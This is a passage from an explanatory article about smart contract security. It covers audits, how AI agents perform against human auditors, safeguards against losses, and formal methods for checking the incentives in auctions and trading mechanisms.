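No audit can show that a contract has no serious flaws. An audit can find many of them before users deposit money, and developers can learn from it which parts nobody has checked. People and AI agents currently find partly different sets of flaws, so a project that uses both will probably miss fewer, but it still has to plan for the flaws that remain.

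### How an audit proceeds

The auditors and developers first agree on a scope, which sets the exact version of the code to review, the parts to leave out, and how many people will work on it for how long. Flaws in the excluded parts can still cause losses. Chaliasos (2026), in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, describes two cryptographic systems that outsiders exploited in 2026 because the developers hadn't properly finished a setup step. Audits usually exclude that step, although he says a very simple prompt to a model detects the mistake at once.

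The next step is the threat model, a list of who might attack and what they control. For a lending contract, it might include a borrower with a flash loan, a token contract that calls back into the lending contract during a payment, and someone with an administrator's stolen key. If the auditors assume that administrators are honest, they may not report a function that lets an administrator take everyone's deposits.

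Auditors do most of their work by reading the code. They trace how money and permissions move through it, compare functions that should make the same checks, and ask the developers what each part is for.

Auditors also fuzz contracts. They write a contract's invariants as code, for example that a lender's assets always cover what it owes depositors. A fuzzer then generates sequences of calls, such as a deposit from one account, a loan to another and a withdrawal, and checks the invariants along the way. A good fuzzer keeps the sequences that reach new parts of the code and tries variations on them. When an invariant fails, it removes the calls that didn't contribute to the failure, so the auditors have a short example to study.

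Fuzzing proves nothing about the call sequences it didn't try, but it works on code too complicated for a solver. Trail of Bits considers it the most effective way to test invariants about rounding, and suggests using it on whatever a formal proof simplified or left out. Echidna, the firm's fuzzer, found the rounding problems in the firm's first review of Balancer. After a later finding that it rated "undetermined severity", the firm recommended fuzzing the rounding direction of every arithmetic operation. A fuzzer can show that a rule fails, but someone still has to work out how much money the failure puts at risk.

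The auditors rate each finding by how much damage it could do and how likely that damage is. The developers then repair the code, and the auditors review the repairs, which can introduce new flaws. Parity's corrected wallet library fixed the flaw behind the July theft but still allowed the November loss. The final report lists the findings, the state of each repair and the limits of the review. A reader who looks only at the number of unresolved findings will miss those limits.

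### Finding one flaw or finding all of them

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report serious flaws. A bounty hunter can choose any project and needs only one flaw to get paid, whereas an auditor is supposed to find every serious flaw in one particular codebase.

If a contract has four serious flaws and an agent has an independent 45% chance of finding each one, the agent will find at least one 91% of the time but all four only 4% of the time. An agent can therefore be very useful for bug bounties, or dangerous if used for theft, and still miss too many flaws to be a good auditor.

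### Eight old audits, repeated by AI agents

The 45% comes from an experiment by Dedaub, a company that sells audits. Mansouri published the results in *AI Smart Contract Audit* in November 2026. Dedaub took eight audits that its staff had finished before they began using AI, and had agents audit the same code without seeing the reports. Six of the projects were written in Solidity, one in the Move language, and one for the TON blockchain. The code ranged from a few hundred lines to more than 12,000. Each original audit took two to four people 4 to 30 working days.

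The simplest set-up was a leading model with one short prompt. Others added checklists or had a model sort through warnings from security scanners. The most elaborate set-ups mapped the project, searched for flaws in parallel and tried to prove each one before reporting it. A model matched the agents' findings to the auditors' reports. People reviewed each agent's ten most severe findings per project, leaving out any the agent had rated below medium.

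On the six Solidity projects, which had 22 serious flaws between them, the median set-up found 45%, up from 23% when Dedaub ran the experiment in June. All the set-ups together found 73%, up from 59%. Across all eight projects, they found just over half:

| Severity | Flaws in the auditors' reports | Found by at least one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 |
| High | 14 | 11 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 |
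| All serious flaws | 61 | 32 |

Mansouri says the medium-severity flaws that agents miss tend to involve business logic, accounting and the project's own specification. Reviewing these parts requires knowing what the project is trying to do. Such flaws can't be safely ignored because of their lower rating, since Balancer's rounding error also looked minor until somebody found a way to magnify it.

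The Move project has a large effect on the overall result. It accounted for 28 of the 61 flaws, and the agents found only 9 of those (up from 3 in June). On the other seven projects they found 23 of 33, or 70%. If most of the Move flaws were of medium severity, the language could explain some of the apparent effect of severity.

The agents also found 16 serious flaws that the auditors had missed, 2 of high severity and 14 of medium severity. The auditors had therefore found 61 of the 77 known serious flaws, or 79%. The list of 61 came from the auditors' own reports, so a comparison that used only that list would have given the auditors a score of 100%.

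These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many flaws nobody found. The agents found 32 of the auditors' 61 flaws, or 52%. If the 48 flaws the agents found in total were also 52% of all the serious flaws in the code, there were about 92. Subtracting the 77 known flaws leaves about 15 that both the auditors and the agents missed. The true number is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for people to find is often hard for agents too, and because people didn't review everything the agents reported.

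### What better results cost

One prompt to a leading model cost about $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code. The most elaborate pipeline scored highest and cost about $756. Even that is cheap compared with paying several auditors for weeks, so price isn't a good reason to skip an AI review before a human one.

Paying for a purpose-built agent seems to bring less of an advantage than it did. In June the best one found 40% of the Solidity flaws and a plain model found 23%. In the second run the figures were 60% and 45%, so a plain model with a single prompt now does better than June's best pipeline. The gap has barely changed in percentage points, from 17 to 15, though Mansouri describes it as closing. Dedaub has rerun its top pipeline on only four of the six Solidity projects, so the new scores may not cover the same code.

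Dedaub ran each agent once, so the variation between runs is unknown. There were only 22 Solidity flaws, so finding one more raises a score by 4.5 percentage points. If any of the eight reports were public, they might have been in newer models' training data. Mansouri's conclusion that AI agents can't yet replace auditors benefits a company that sells audits, although publishing 16 of its own misses goes against the company's interest.

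The experiment compared people working without AI to AI working alone, so it didn't measure what they achieve together. Dedaub's auditors now use AI, and Mansouri says it has improved their coverage. The 16 extra flaws make that plausible, provided the auditors don't read less carefully because an agent has already checked the code.

### Bugs that break an unwritten rule

If agents miss flaws because they don't know what the code is for, telling them its purpose should help. Anthropic tested this in December 2026 on logic bugs, which break a program's unwritten rules, usually without causing a crash.

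The researchers collected 21 past bugs from ordinary software, including the database SQLite and several programs for compressing data or reading images. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty source code and asked it for inputs that would trigger the bug. An input counted if the faulty and repaired versions gave different results. In half of the trials, the model also received the rule that the bug broke. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS*, reports the results of four methods:

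| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model tries to argue in prose that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| The model helps to run a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |
| The model directs a symbolic execution tool | 0 | 2 confirmed, out of 13 the model noticed while reading |

Knowing the rule nearly doubled what code review found. This suggests that developers should write down a smart contract's invariants and give them to the agents along with the code. But the researchers supplied the rule that was broken, whereas a contract might have 50 rules, and nobody knows in advance which will fail. At Dedaub's price for a single prompt, checking 50 rules separately would cost roughly $650 to $1,100 per 10,000 lines, which most projects could afford, but it wouldn't help with a rule that nobody had thought of.

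If developers have written no rules, a model can suggest some. Researchers at Anthropic built an agent that infers rules from function names, comments and documentation, then writes tests that check each rule on many inputs. People should review these rules before relying on them, since a rule inferred from faulty code may include the fault.

Auditors still have reason to use fuzzing despite its poor results. Programs like SQLite have been through years of fuzzing, so their remaining bugs are probably ones that fuzzers are bad at finding. A new contract has no such history, and its developers can express many of its rules as simple comparisons of balances.

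Newer models also do better without being told the rule. With code review alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, according to Pogorelec. The scoring was generous, since each model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. Software could sort the good inputs from the bad by comparing against a repaired version. Auditors don't have one, so a person may have to investigate every claim.

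### Agents that build the auditors' tools

Auditors can also use agents for work that is easier to check than a list of suspected flaws. Trail of Bits did this for its review of Miden, a system that runs programs and produces cryptographic proofs that they ran correctly. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, explains that part of Miden is written in its own low-level language, which had almost no tools. The code wasn't finished, so the auditors spent the six months before the review having agents build the tools they needed.

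Within a few days, the agents produced a working prototype of an editor extension for reading the code. A decompiler, which turns low-level instructions into something more readable, took months. A wrong translation could have hidden a flaw from everyone who relied on the decompiler, so the auditors limited it to a subset of the language that it could translate correctly. They used one company's model to write the decompiler and another's to review it, and had agents compare its output with the original code on randomly chosen procedures. They turned each error into a permanent test.

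The agents also built a tool that searches the code for known kinds of mistake, and they modelled the system in Lean. The Lean work produced 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library. Tolmach and Klaus note that a formal model is useful even without a complete proof, because a fuzzer can compare the real program's behaviour with the model's.

According to Dahlgren, the tools found real security problems. In one, the code didn't check a value supplied by the person producing a proof, so that person could have forged signatures and stolen users' funds. Nobody reviewed the same code without the tools, so it's unclear how many of these problems the auditors would have found anyway. Few projects can give their auditors six months' notice, though auditors can reuse a tool built for a common language like Solidity in many audits.

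In this arrangement, people decide what to look for and agents do work that would otherwise be too expensive. An agent's mistake also does less harm when a proof checker or a comparison with the original code can expose it.

### Who checks what the agents report?

Agents can produce findings faster than people can check them. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe scanning OpenVM, another system that produces proofs about programs, with four leading models. The models labelled several findings "Critical" or "High". All were valid observations about the code, but none was exploitable. The researchers then ran their company's specialised AI auditor for more than nine and a half hours. A quick look through its many findings turned up a critical flaw in one of OpenVM's libraries, which the developers fixed. The researchers didn't have time to examine all the others in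 depth.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic had collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by May 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8% of those, but the reviewed findings probably weren't a random sample, so the rest may be less reliable. Only 97 fixes had reached the affected projects.

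Least Authority's *Avoiding Knowledge Collapse in Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Security Audits* argues that auditors will increasingly earn their fees by interpreting, ranking and verifying findings. So a high number of findings is weak evidence of an audit's quality. Trail of Bits says its AI-assisted auditors find 200 bugs a week "on the right engagements", a figure that would be more informative with a breakdown by severity.

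It makes sense to run AI agents first and fix what they find, so that human auditors don't spend paid time on simple mistakes. Chaliasos thinks people are still best at working out an incomplete threat model, questioning a project's assumptions and judging how contracts interact. Dedaub's agents did worst in some of the same areas. Agents can then check each repair, as long as someone confirms that normal transactions still work. Using several agents adds less protection if they all run on similar models, which may miss the same flaws.

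### Limiting the loss from what everyone missed

Developers can reduce the damage from an undiscovered flaw, but each safeguard has a cost:

| Safeguard | How it limits losses | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on deposits | Less money is at risk while the contract is new | Attackers can wait until the cap rises |
| Limit on withdrawals | A thief needs longer to take everything | Users may be unable to leave in a crisis |
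| Delay on changes | Users can inspect a change or leave before it applies | Repairs have to wait too |
| Power to pause | Somebody can stop an attack in progress | The same person can freeze honest users' money |
| Bug bounty | People who find a flaw can earn money by reporting it | Staff have to sort through bad reports |
| Monitoring | People can respond sooner | It may be too late if the attack takes one transaction |

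A cap is the simplest of these. If a contract accepts only $1 million in its first month, a flaw in it can cost depositors about that much at most. Other contracts can still lose more if they accept its shares as collateral, so the cap should cover them as well. A month without a theft under a low cap is weak evidence that the contract is safe, because a thief who knows of a flaw has a reason to wait until the cap rises.

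For pause powers, the main choice is who holds them. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, gathered records of 705 exploits and other failures and examined 52 emergency responses closely. Where a fixed group of key holders could act, they typically contained the attack in about 30 minutes. Committees with delegated powers took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. Elem and Talmon compare such arrangements with a formula that amounts to this:

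expected cost = cost of the power existing + chance of an attack × (time to stop it × loss per minute + disruption from stopping it)

Suppose a contract holds $100 million and has a 2% chance each year of an attack that takes $1 million a minute. If one key holder can pause it within 30 minutes, the expected loss is 2% of $30 million, or $600,000 a year. If a committee needs 75 minutes to pause it, the expected loss is $1.5 million. But if the single key can also replace the contract's code, and there is a 1% chance each year that somebody steals the key and takes everything, the key holder's expected loss rises by $1 million to $1.6 million. That is more than the committee's, assuming nobody corrupts the committee. A key that can only pause the contract avoids most of that extra cost.

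Even 30 minutes is too slow for an attack that takes a single transaction, unless the attacker has to repeat it elsewhere. An alternative is to check transactions before they take effect. Elem and Talmon describe a system on Linea, a network built on Ethereum, where developers can register rules their contracts must never break. The computer that orders the network's transactions simulates each one first and drops any that would break a rule. Euler has adopted a rule for this system that no healthy account may become open to liquidation within one transaction. This is close to the check that Euler's donation function lacked. The system can enforce only the rules that somebody has written, and users have to trust whoever runs the computer.

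### When the emergency power is missing

A power to pause a contract can expire before it is needed, as happened at Balancer. Its developers had allowed pauses only for a fixed period after each pool opened, so that users would eventually know that nobody could freeze their money. During the attack in November 2025, Balancer said that many of the affected pools were too old to pause (FXStreet, 2025). Users lost money partly because of this limit. Elem and Talmon add that the newer version of those pools was still within its pause period, and that the team paused it after a monitoring service detected the attack.

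A permanent power to pause creates other problems. If a lending contract stops all activity during a crash, borrowers can't add collateral and may be liquidated as soon as it restarts. Developers can reduce this harm by pausing only new loans and withdrawals while letting people repay debts. They can also make each pause end automatically unless a vote extends it, so someone who steals a key can't freeze the contract indefinitely.

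### When the attacker gets the emergency power

In the April 2026 theft from Drift, the attacker first took over the administrative powers of the service's Security Council, as Garcia (2026) reported. The council had five members, and any two could approve a change. According to BlockSec, the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign harmful instructions in advance, and later used the powers gained this way to relax the protections on withdrawals. Blockaid, which sells a service for checking what people are about to sign, says the council's decisions took effect immediately.

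Drift's withdrawal protections gave little security because whoever controlled the council could switch them off at once. A safer rule would let changes that tighten protections apply immediately but delay changes that loosen them. Under that rule, a thief with stolen signatures could still have frozen Drift but would have had to wait to raise a limit, and the other council members might have noticed in time to cancel the change.

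A delay alone isn't enough. Moonwell's repair had to wait five days while liquidators kept taking collateral at a false price. A power to immediately pause only liquidations would have prevented some of those seizures, but it would also have left lenders exposed if the price of ether had fallen before the vote ended. The developers would therefore have needed to decide beforehand how long such a pause could last.

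### Bounties and renewed audits

Bounties and audits remain useful after launch, though AI is changing both. Chaliasos says AI-written reports, many of them worthless, are flooding bounty programmes, and that closing a programme in response is becoming normal. He advises projects to sort reports faster and perhaps charge for bad ones instead, because closing a programme also turns away people who have found real flaws. Even a well-run bounty can pay far less than theft. Euler's thief, for example, took nearly 200 times the reward on offer.

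Chaliasos also considers most three-year-old audits almost worthless, even if the code hasn't changed. His company sells audits, but Balancer's history supports his view, since auditors in 2021 had less reason to treat a small rounding error as urgent. He recommends that critical projects repeat their audits with a different team or method. When somebody finds a flaw, the developers should also teach their AI tools to look for the same kind of flaw elsewhere in the code.

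The median AI set-up in Dedaub's experiment roughly doubled its score in four months, so an AI review can go out of date much faster than a human one. At the prices Dedaub paid, rerunning a single prompt on a typical contract costs about $20 or less each time a better model comes out. Attackers can do the same, which makes small projects more attractive targets than before. The security company PeckShield counted 16 crypto hacks in January 2026 and a record 50 in August, according to Chaliasos, who attributes the rise largely to the falling cost of finding and exploiting flaws.

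## How can the incentives in an auction or market rule be checked?

An auditor can confirm that an auction contract sells to the highest bidder and charges the correct price without knowing whether bidders have a reason to bid honestly. That depends on how much each bidder could gain by bidding dishonestly. A checker can calculate this gain exactly for some rules, and researchers have computer-checked proofs that it is zero for a few. All these results depend on assumptions about who the bidders are, what they can see and who runs the auction.

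### Measuring what a lie is worth

As before, v_i is bidder i's private value and p_i is the payment. Let x_i be the bidder's chance of winning. The bidder's expected surplus, or utility, is

u_i = v_i · x_i − p_i

Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, give the usual strict definition of incentive compatibility. Write b_−i for everybody else's reports. Then for every bidder, every value v_i, every b_−i and every false report b,

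u_i(v_i, b_−i) ≥ u_i(b, b_−i)

Honesty is then a dominant strategy, which means that it is a bidder's best choice whatever the others do. Regret turns this yes-or-no condition into an amount:

regret_i = max over b of [u_i(b, b_−i) − u_i(v_i, b_−i)]

Regret can't be negative, because the truthful report is one of the possible values of b. A mechanism is incentive compatible exactly when regret is zero for every bidder in every case.

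In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, suppose Ann and Ben have the same values as before (10 and 6) and Ben bids 6:

| Ann's bid | Result | Ann's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (honest) | Wins and pays 10 | 0 |
| 8 | Wins and pays 8 | 2 |
| 6.01 | Wins and pays 6.01 | 3.99 |
| 5 | Loses | 0 |

Ann's regret is almost 4. If she bids 10, Ben's regret is zero, since he could win only by paying more than the item is worth to him. If Ben had bid 1, Ann's regret would have been almost 9. One set of bids is therefore little evidence about a rule. A checker has to find the largest regret over all values and bids, or accept an average instead.

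Averaging leads to a weaker standard called Bayesian incentive compatibility. Honesty only has to be best on average, provided that the other bidders are honest and their values follow a known distribution. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the winner pays half their own report. A bidder with value v who reports r wins with probability r/10, so on average they earn

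(r/10) · (v − r/2)

This is largest when r = v, so the rule meets the weaker standard. But if Ann knows that Ben has reported 6, she can report slightly more than 6, pay about 3 and earn almost 7, instead of the 5 she would earn by reporting honestly. Pending transactions on Ethereum are usually public, so a contract that relies on the weaker standard has to hide the bids until bidding closes.

### Myerson's test

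Comparing every possible value with every possible lie takes a lot of work. Roger Myerson found a shortcut in 1981 for rules in which a single number describes what each bidder wants, as in an auction of one item. With everyone else's bids fixed, the rule has to meet two conditions:

- A higher bid never lowers the bidder's chance of winning.
- The payment follows from how that chance rises with the bid.

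The first condition comes from comparing two possible values for the same bidder, a low one v and a high one w. A bidder with value v must not gain by claiming w, and a bidder with value w must not gain by claiming v:

v · x(v) − p(v) ≥ v · x(w) − p(w)
w · x(w) − p(w) ≥ w · x(v) − p(v)

Adding these cancels the payments and leaves

(w − v) · (x(w) − x(v)) ≥ 0

Since w is larger than v, the chance of winning with w can't be smaller.

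To meet the second condition, assuming a bid of zero costs nothing, a bidder must pay a sum for each jump in her chance of winning up to her own bid. That sum is the bid at which the jump occurs multiplied by the size of the jump. In the second-price auction, Ann's chance jumps from 0 to 1 at Ben's bid of 6, so she pays 6. If a rule instead gave her a 50% chance of winning for bids between 4 and 8 and a certain win above 8, a bid of 10 would have to cost ½ × 4 + ½ × 8, which is also 6.

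A checker can confirm that each bidder's chance of winning never falls as their bid rises, then recalculate the payments to see whether they match the formula. The first-price auction passes the first check but fails the second, because it charges Ann 10 where the formula gives 6. A rule that discards bids above 8 as suspicious fails the first check, because Ann would win with a bid of 7 and lose with her honest bid of 10. No change to the payments could fix that.

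Contracts calculate in whole numbers, which makes the payment condition slightly looser. *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* (2025) states a version of Myerson's result that also covers discrete values and allows a range of payments instead of a single one. If bids and values are whole numbers and Ben wins ties, Ann must bid at least 7 to beat his bid of 6, and any price from 6 to 7 gives her no reason to misreport her value. A specification that required a price of exactly 6 could therefore reject a contract with sound incentives.

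### Testing a rule from the outside

Bidders in an advertising auction usually can't see the code that runs it. Milionis and Pires studied how many trial runs it takes to check an auction's incentives without seeing the code. Their work was partly a response to the US Justice Department's 2023 allegations that some auctions didn't reward honest bidding.

Checking for perfect compliance this way is hopeless. Even if each of 30 bidders can choose only a high or a low bid, there are more than a billion combinations, and the single bad one could be anywhere. Milionis and Pires therefore test for something weaker. Their method tells a compliant rule from one that would need different outcomes in at least some share ε of all bid combinations before it complied. For the rule that picks winners, the number of trials grows in proportion to

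n · log(m) / ε

where n is the number of bidders and m the number of possible bids. With 10 bidders and ε at 1%, n/ε is 1,000, to which the logarithm and a constant add more. The method never rejects a compliant rule, and Milionis and Pires prove that no other method could need far fewer trials.

This test takes little enough computation to be practical, but it treats all combinations of bids as equally important. A rule could pass while failing in half a percent of cases, and those might be the auctions with the most money at stake.

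The tester also has to change one person's bid while keeping everyone else's the same. Records of past auctions rarely include two auctions that differ in only one bid, so a bidder who has only those records can't run the test. Anyone can run it on a copy of a public smart contract. But when the code is available, it may be better to attempt a proof, which would cover every combination of bids.

### Proofs about auctions

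Myerson's test doesn't cover bidders who want packages of items, because such a bidder has a separate value for each package. A common rule for these sales is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which extends the second-price auction. It chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner then pays for the loss that their presence causes the other bidders:

payment = best total value for the others if this bidder stayed away − value the others get in the chosen allocation

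With one item, Ann pays 6 − 0 = 6, as before. Honesty is best because a bidder's surplus equals their own value for the allocation plus the others' reported values, minus an amount they can't influence. An honest report makes the mechanism maximise the sum of those values.

Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2013), in *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code*, described this mechanism in the interactive prover Isabelle. They proved three properties:

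- Every valid set of bids produces an outcome.
- The outcome never sells the same item twice, sells only items that exist and never charges a negative price.
- The outcome is unique.

They also had Isabelle generate a working program, which required two definitions of the auction, one that reads like a textbook and one that a computer can carry out step by step. In 2013 they were still working on part of the proof that the two agree. *Set Theory or Higher Order Logic to Represent Auction Concepts in Isabelle?* (2014) reports theorems that connect them, so properties proved of the textbook version also hold for the program. The code around that program, which reads bids from a website or database, remains unverified.

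None of the three properties concerns incentives. The description starts from bids and leaves out what the items are worth to the bidders. An auction that gave everything to the lowest bidder for free could satisfy all three properties if it had a rule for ties.

Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2016), in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, walk through an Isabelle proof that honest bidding is best in a second-price auction of one item. They also describe a 2009 project in which Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos used a model checker, a program that searches every state of a system. That team replaced exact bids with categories such as "higher than the bidder's value", which left so few cases that the program checked the property for any number of bidders in a quarter of a second.

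### Comparing two runs of the same auction

Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2015), in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, treated honesty as a comparison between two runs of one program. The program calculates a bidder's utility. In both runs the bidder has the same true value and the other bidders behave the same way. The bidder reports honestly in the first run and may report anything in the second. The prover then has to show that

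utility in run 1 ≥ utility in run 2

Ordinary invariants, such as "no item is sold twice", describe a single run, so they can't express this condition, which compares two runs. Solvers can often prove the condition quickly because the two runs share most of their steps.

Barthe and colleagues used the method to produce what they describe as the first formal verification that VCG rewards honesty. They then verified a much more complicated mechanism that turns almost any method of choosing outcomes into one that meets the Bayesian standard. It does this by drawing imaginary bidders at random and matching the real one against them. Solvers proved all but three of the required facts. The researchers proved two by hand in the Coq prover. They used EasyCrypt, a tool designed for cryptography, to prove the third, that the random matching leaves the overall distribution of bidders unchanged.

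Barthe and colleagues hoped that proofs would also help bidders trust a mechanism. They cite a study of school admissions in Denver and New Orleans, where officials told parents to list schools in their true order of preference. Few of the parents interviewed believed this advice, and parents commonly followed strategies based on misunderstandings of the system. In an Israeli system that matched psychology students to graduate programmes, nearly 20% of applicants clearly misreported their preferences, although honesty was their best strategy.

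A machine-checked proof may not persuade parents who didn't believe the officials, but it could help a journalist or parents' group check the officials' claim independently. Even with a proof, a designer can't assume that people will be honest just because honesty is in their interest, and any prediction of how well the mechanism will work has to allow for mistaken bids.

### Auction theory in Lean

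Two Lean libraries for this field appeared in June 2026, independently and under the same name. *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one with more than 1,300 theorems and supporting results, including verified results on the second-price auction, VCG and Myerson's revenue-maximising auction. AI tools were very good at routine proofs, but they sometimes wrote definitions that didn't describe the intended economic object. The researchers therefore had a person who knew the field check each formal statement. A mistake in a shared definition of "bidder" or "utility" would affect every theorem that uses it.

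To formalise papers quickly, Garg (2026) lets a language model write all the Lean code in *EconCSLib*. The library contains 986,391 lines and covers 20 complete research papers, 14 of them Garg's own. Formalising one paper uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month plan. A reader checks only a short file with the paper's definitions and theorems, since Lean checks the rest. Garg says that mistakes are most common in translating a paper's statements into Lean, and that people haven't validated much of the supporting library code.

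More recent papers on new mechanisms include Lean proofs from the start. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026), on advertising auctions, has machine-checked proofs of every formal result in its main theoretical sections. It lists two things it didn't formalise, including whether its main algorithm eventually reaches the right answer. *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (2026) proves properties of a new matching rule using definitions from an EconCSLib library. Its Lean version uses real numbers and can't run, so a separate Python program does the matching. Anyone using that program would still have to check that it does what the theorem describes.

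### Two licences for nothing

A mechanism can have zero regret and still be a bad way to sell something. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2004) gives an example with two radio licences and three bidders. Bidder 1 offers $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence. Bidders 2 and 3 each offer $2 billion for one licence.

VCG gives the licences to bidders 2 and 3, who together value them at $4 billion. Without bidder 2, the best total for the others would have been $2 billion, either from selling the pair to bidder 1 or from selling one licence to bidder 3. With bidder 2 present, bidder 3 still gets a licence worth $2 billion. Bidder 2's presence does not reduce the others' total, so bidder 2 pays nothing. Bidder 3 pays nothing for the same reason, so the seller gives away both licences.

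Without bidder 3, the seller would have received $2 billion. Ausubel and Milgrom think the risk of such low revenue rules out VCG for most practical sales.

Caminati and colleagues work through a version of this example in the paper that presents their proofs. Zero isn't a negative price, so the result satisfies everything they proved. A seller who cares about revenue has to add a revenue requirement to the specification, such as that no group of losing bidders offered more for the items than the winners paid. VCG would fail this requirement here because bidder 1 offered $2 billion.

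### Bidders who work together

Regret is measured for one bidder at a time, so it can't detect a profitable agreement between two of them. Suppose bidders 2 and 3 each value a licence at only $0.5 billion, while bidder 1 still offers $2 billion for the pair of licences. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Bids by 2 and 3 | Winner | Bidder 2's payment | Bidder 2's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
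| 0.5 and 0.5 (honest) | Bidder 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 0.5 | Bidders 2 and 3 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 2 and 2 | Bidders 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

Bidder 2 loses $1 billion by exaggerating alone, and regret is zero when everyone bids honestly. But if bidder 2 and another bidder both exaggerate, each gets a licence for nothing. The seller loses the $1 billion that bidder 1 would have paid, and the licences go to bidders who value them less than bidder 1 does.

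A checker can look for such agreements by letting a group of bidders choose their reports together and measuring the group's total gain. Twenty bidders can form about a million groups, so searching them all soon becomes impractical, though testing every pair would have found this problem. Caminati and colleagues acknowledge that the most prominent auction failures often involve rivals who collude or threaten each other, which their proofs can't prevent.

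### One person with several accounts

One person could also use two accounts to bid as both bidder 2 and bidder 3, without needing anyone else's cooperation. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call a bid under an invented identity a false-name bid. They were thinking of people with several email addresses, but anyone can also create as many Ethereum accounts as they like.

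In one of their examples, a bidder values each of two items at 7 and the pair at 14. A rival offers 12 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. If the bidder uses one name, they win both items and pay 12. If they use two names and bid 7 for a different item under each, they pay 12 − 7 = 5 per item, or 10 in total. The bidder saves 2 without lying about the value of anything.

A proof that VCG rewards honesty doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each bidder submits one report. For a contract, the proof has to assume that a bidder may control any number of accounts. The second-price auction of a single item remains safe under that assumption, since a bidder's extra bids can only raise the price they pay. When bidders can bid on packages of items, Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction can both withstand false names and always give the items to the people who value them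 most.

VCG is safe from false names when the items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a rise in the price of one item never makes a bidder want another item less. In the licence example, bidder 1 breaks this condition because one licence is useless without the other. If bidder 1 valued each licence at $1 billion, bidders 2 and 3 would pay $1 billion each. But Ausubel and Milgrom show that if even one bidder breaks the condition, the other bidders could have values that cause all these problems again.

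The seller could accept only bids that treat the items as substitutes, and Yokoo and colleagues' guarantee requires both the submitted bids and the true values to meet that condition. But then a company that needs both licences can't say so in its bid, and may pay for one it can't use.

### Sellers who break their own rules

So far we have assumed that the seller follows the rules. But a seller can add a fake bid to a second-price auction, as in the first section, and if the bids are private, Ann can't tell it from a real one.

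Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a mechanism credible if the seller can't gain by breaking the rules in ways that no single bidder would detect. They compare auctions that maximise the seller's revenue and charge only the winner, for bidders whose values are independent and come from the same distribution. In this setting no auction can be sealed-bid, reward honesty and be credible all at once:

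| Auction | Sealed bids | Honesty is a dominant strategy | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first-price auction, Ann pays what she bid, so the seller gains nothing by lying about Ben's bid. In an ascending auction, the seller could invent rival bids after Ben drops out at 6. But the seller doesn't know how high Ann will bid, and each invented bid risks losing the sale. If the seller chose the best minimum price at the start, inventing bids doesn't raise the seller's revenue on average.

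*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if only the seller knows the item's cost to them, even the best first-price auction stops being credible, though an ascending auction can still be credible.

A smart contract removes some of these opportunities because it charges the second-highest bid it has received, and anybody can check the calculation. But the seller can still bid 9 from another account, and the contract cannot determine who controls that account. If the bids are visible before the auction closes, the seller can wait for Ann's bid of 10 and then bid 9.99. A checker therefore has to examine what the seller can see and when, as well as what the code does with the bids.

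### The profit from choosing the order

Somebody also has to decide which bids and trades reach the contract, and in what order. On a blockchain this is whoever assembles the next block of transactions, here called the block producer. Take the pool of 10 ether and 20,000 dollar tokens from the first section, with no fees. One customer wants to spend $20,000 on ether and another wants to sell 2.5 ether:

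| Who trades first | Seller receives | Buyer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | $4,000 | 6.94 ether |
| Buyer | $13,333 | 5 ether |

The seller gains $9,333 by going second and might share some of that with the block producer. Neither customer has lied, and the contract has worked correctly.

Babel, Daian and colleagues (2021), in *Clockwork Finance*, built a tool that measures this kind of profit. They define extractable value as the most that one participant can gain from any block they are able to produce:

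extractable value = max over possible blocks of (participant's balance after the block − balance before)

Extractable value resembles regret, since it compares the participant's best choice with a baseline while everyone else's transactions stay the same. But the participant chooses which transactions to add or leave out and how to order them, rather than what to report. The definition also gives a test for new contracts, in which a contract doesn't combine safely with the existing ones if adding it greatly increases the extractable value. Bartoletti and colleagues' test from the first section applies a similar idea.

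A developer gives the tool the current balances, the waiting transactions and a mathematical model of each contract. The tool tries the possible orders of the transactions and calculates the result of each. It skips orders that are bound to give the same result as another, such as those that differ only in which of two trades in unrelated pools comes first. The models leave out many of the conditions that make a real contract reject a transaction, so the search can report profits that don't exist, but it shouldn't miss any that the supplied transactions allow. Replaying the reported orders on Ethereum's actual state then removes the false reports.

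The developer can also ask for a proof that nobody can make a profit. If the claim is false, the tool returns a way of making one and a formula for its size. In one past case, a trader had made 76 ether from a price difference between two markets, and the tool found that 123 ether had been available. In another test, it examined a vote that people could win with borrowed tokens, much like Beanstalk's, and worked out when the vote was unsafe:

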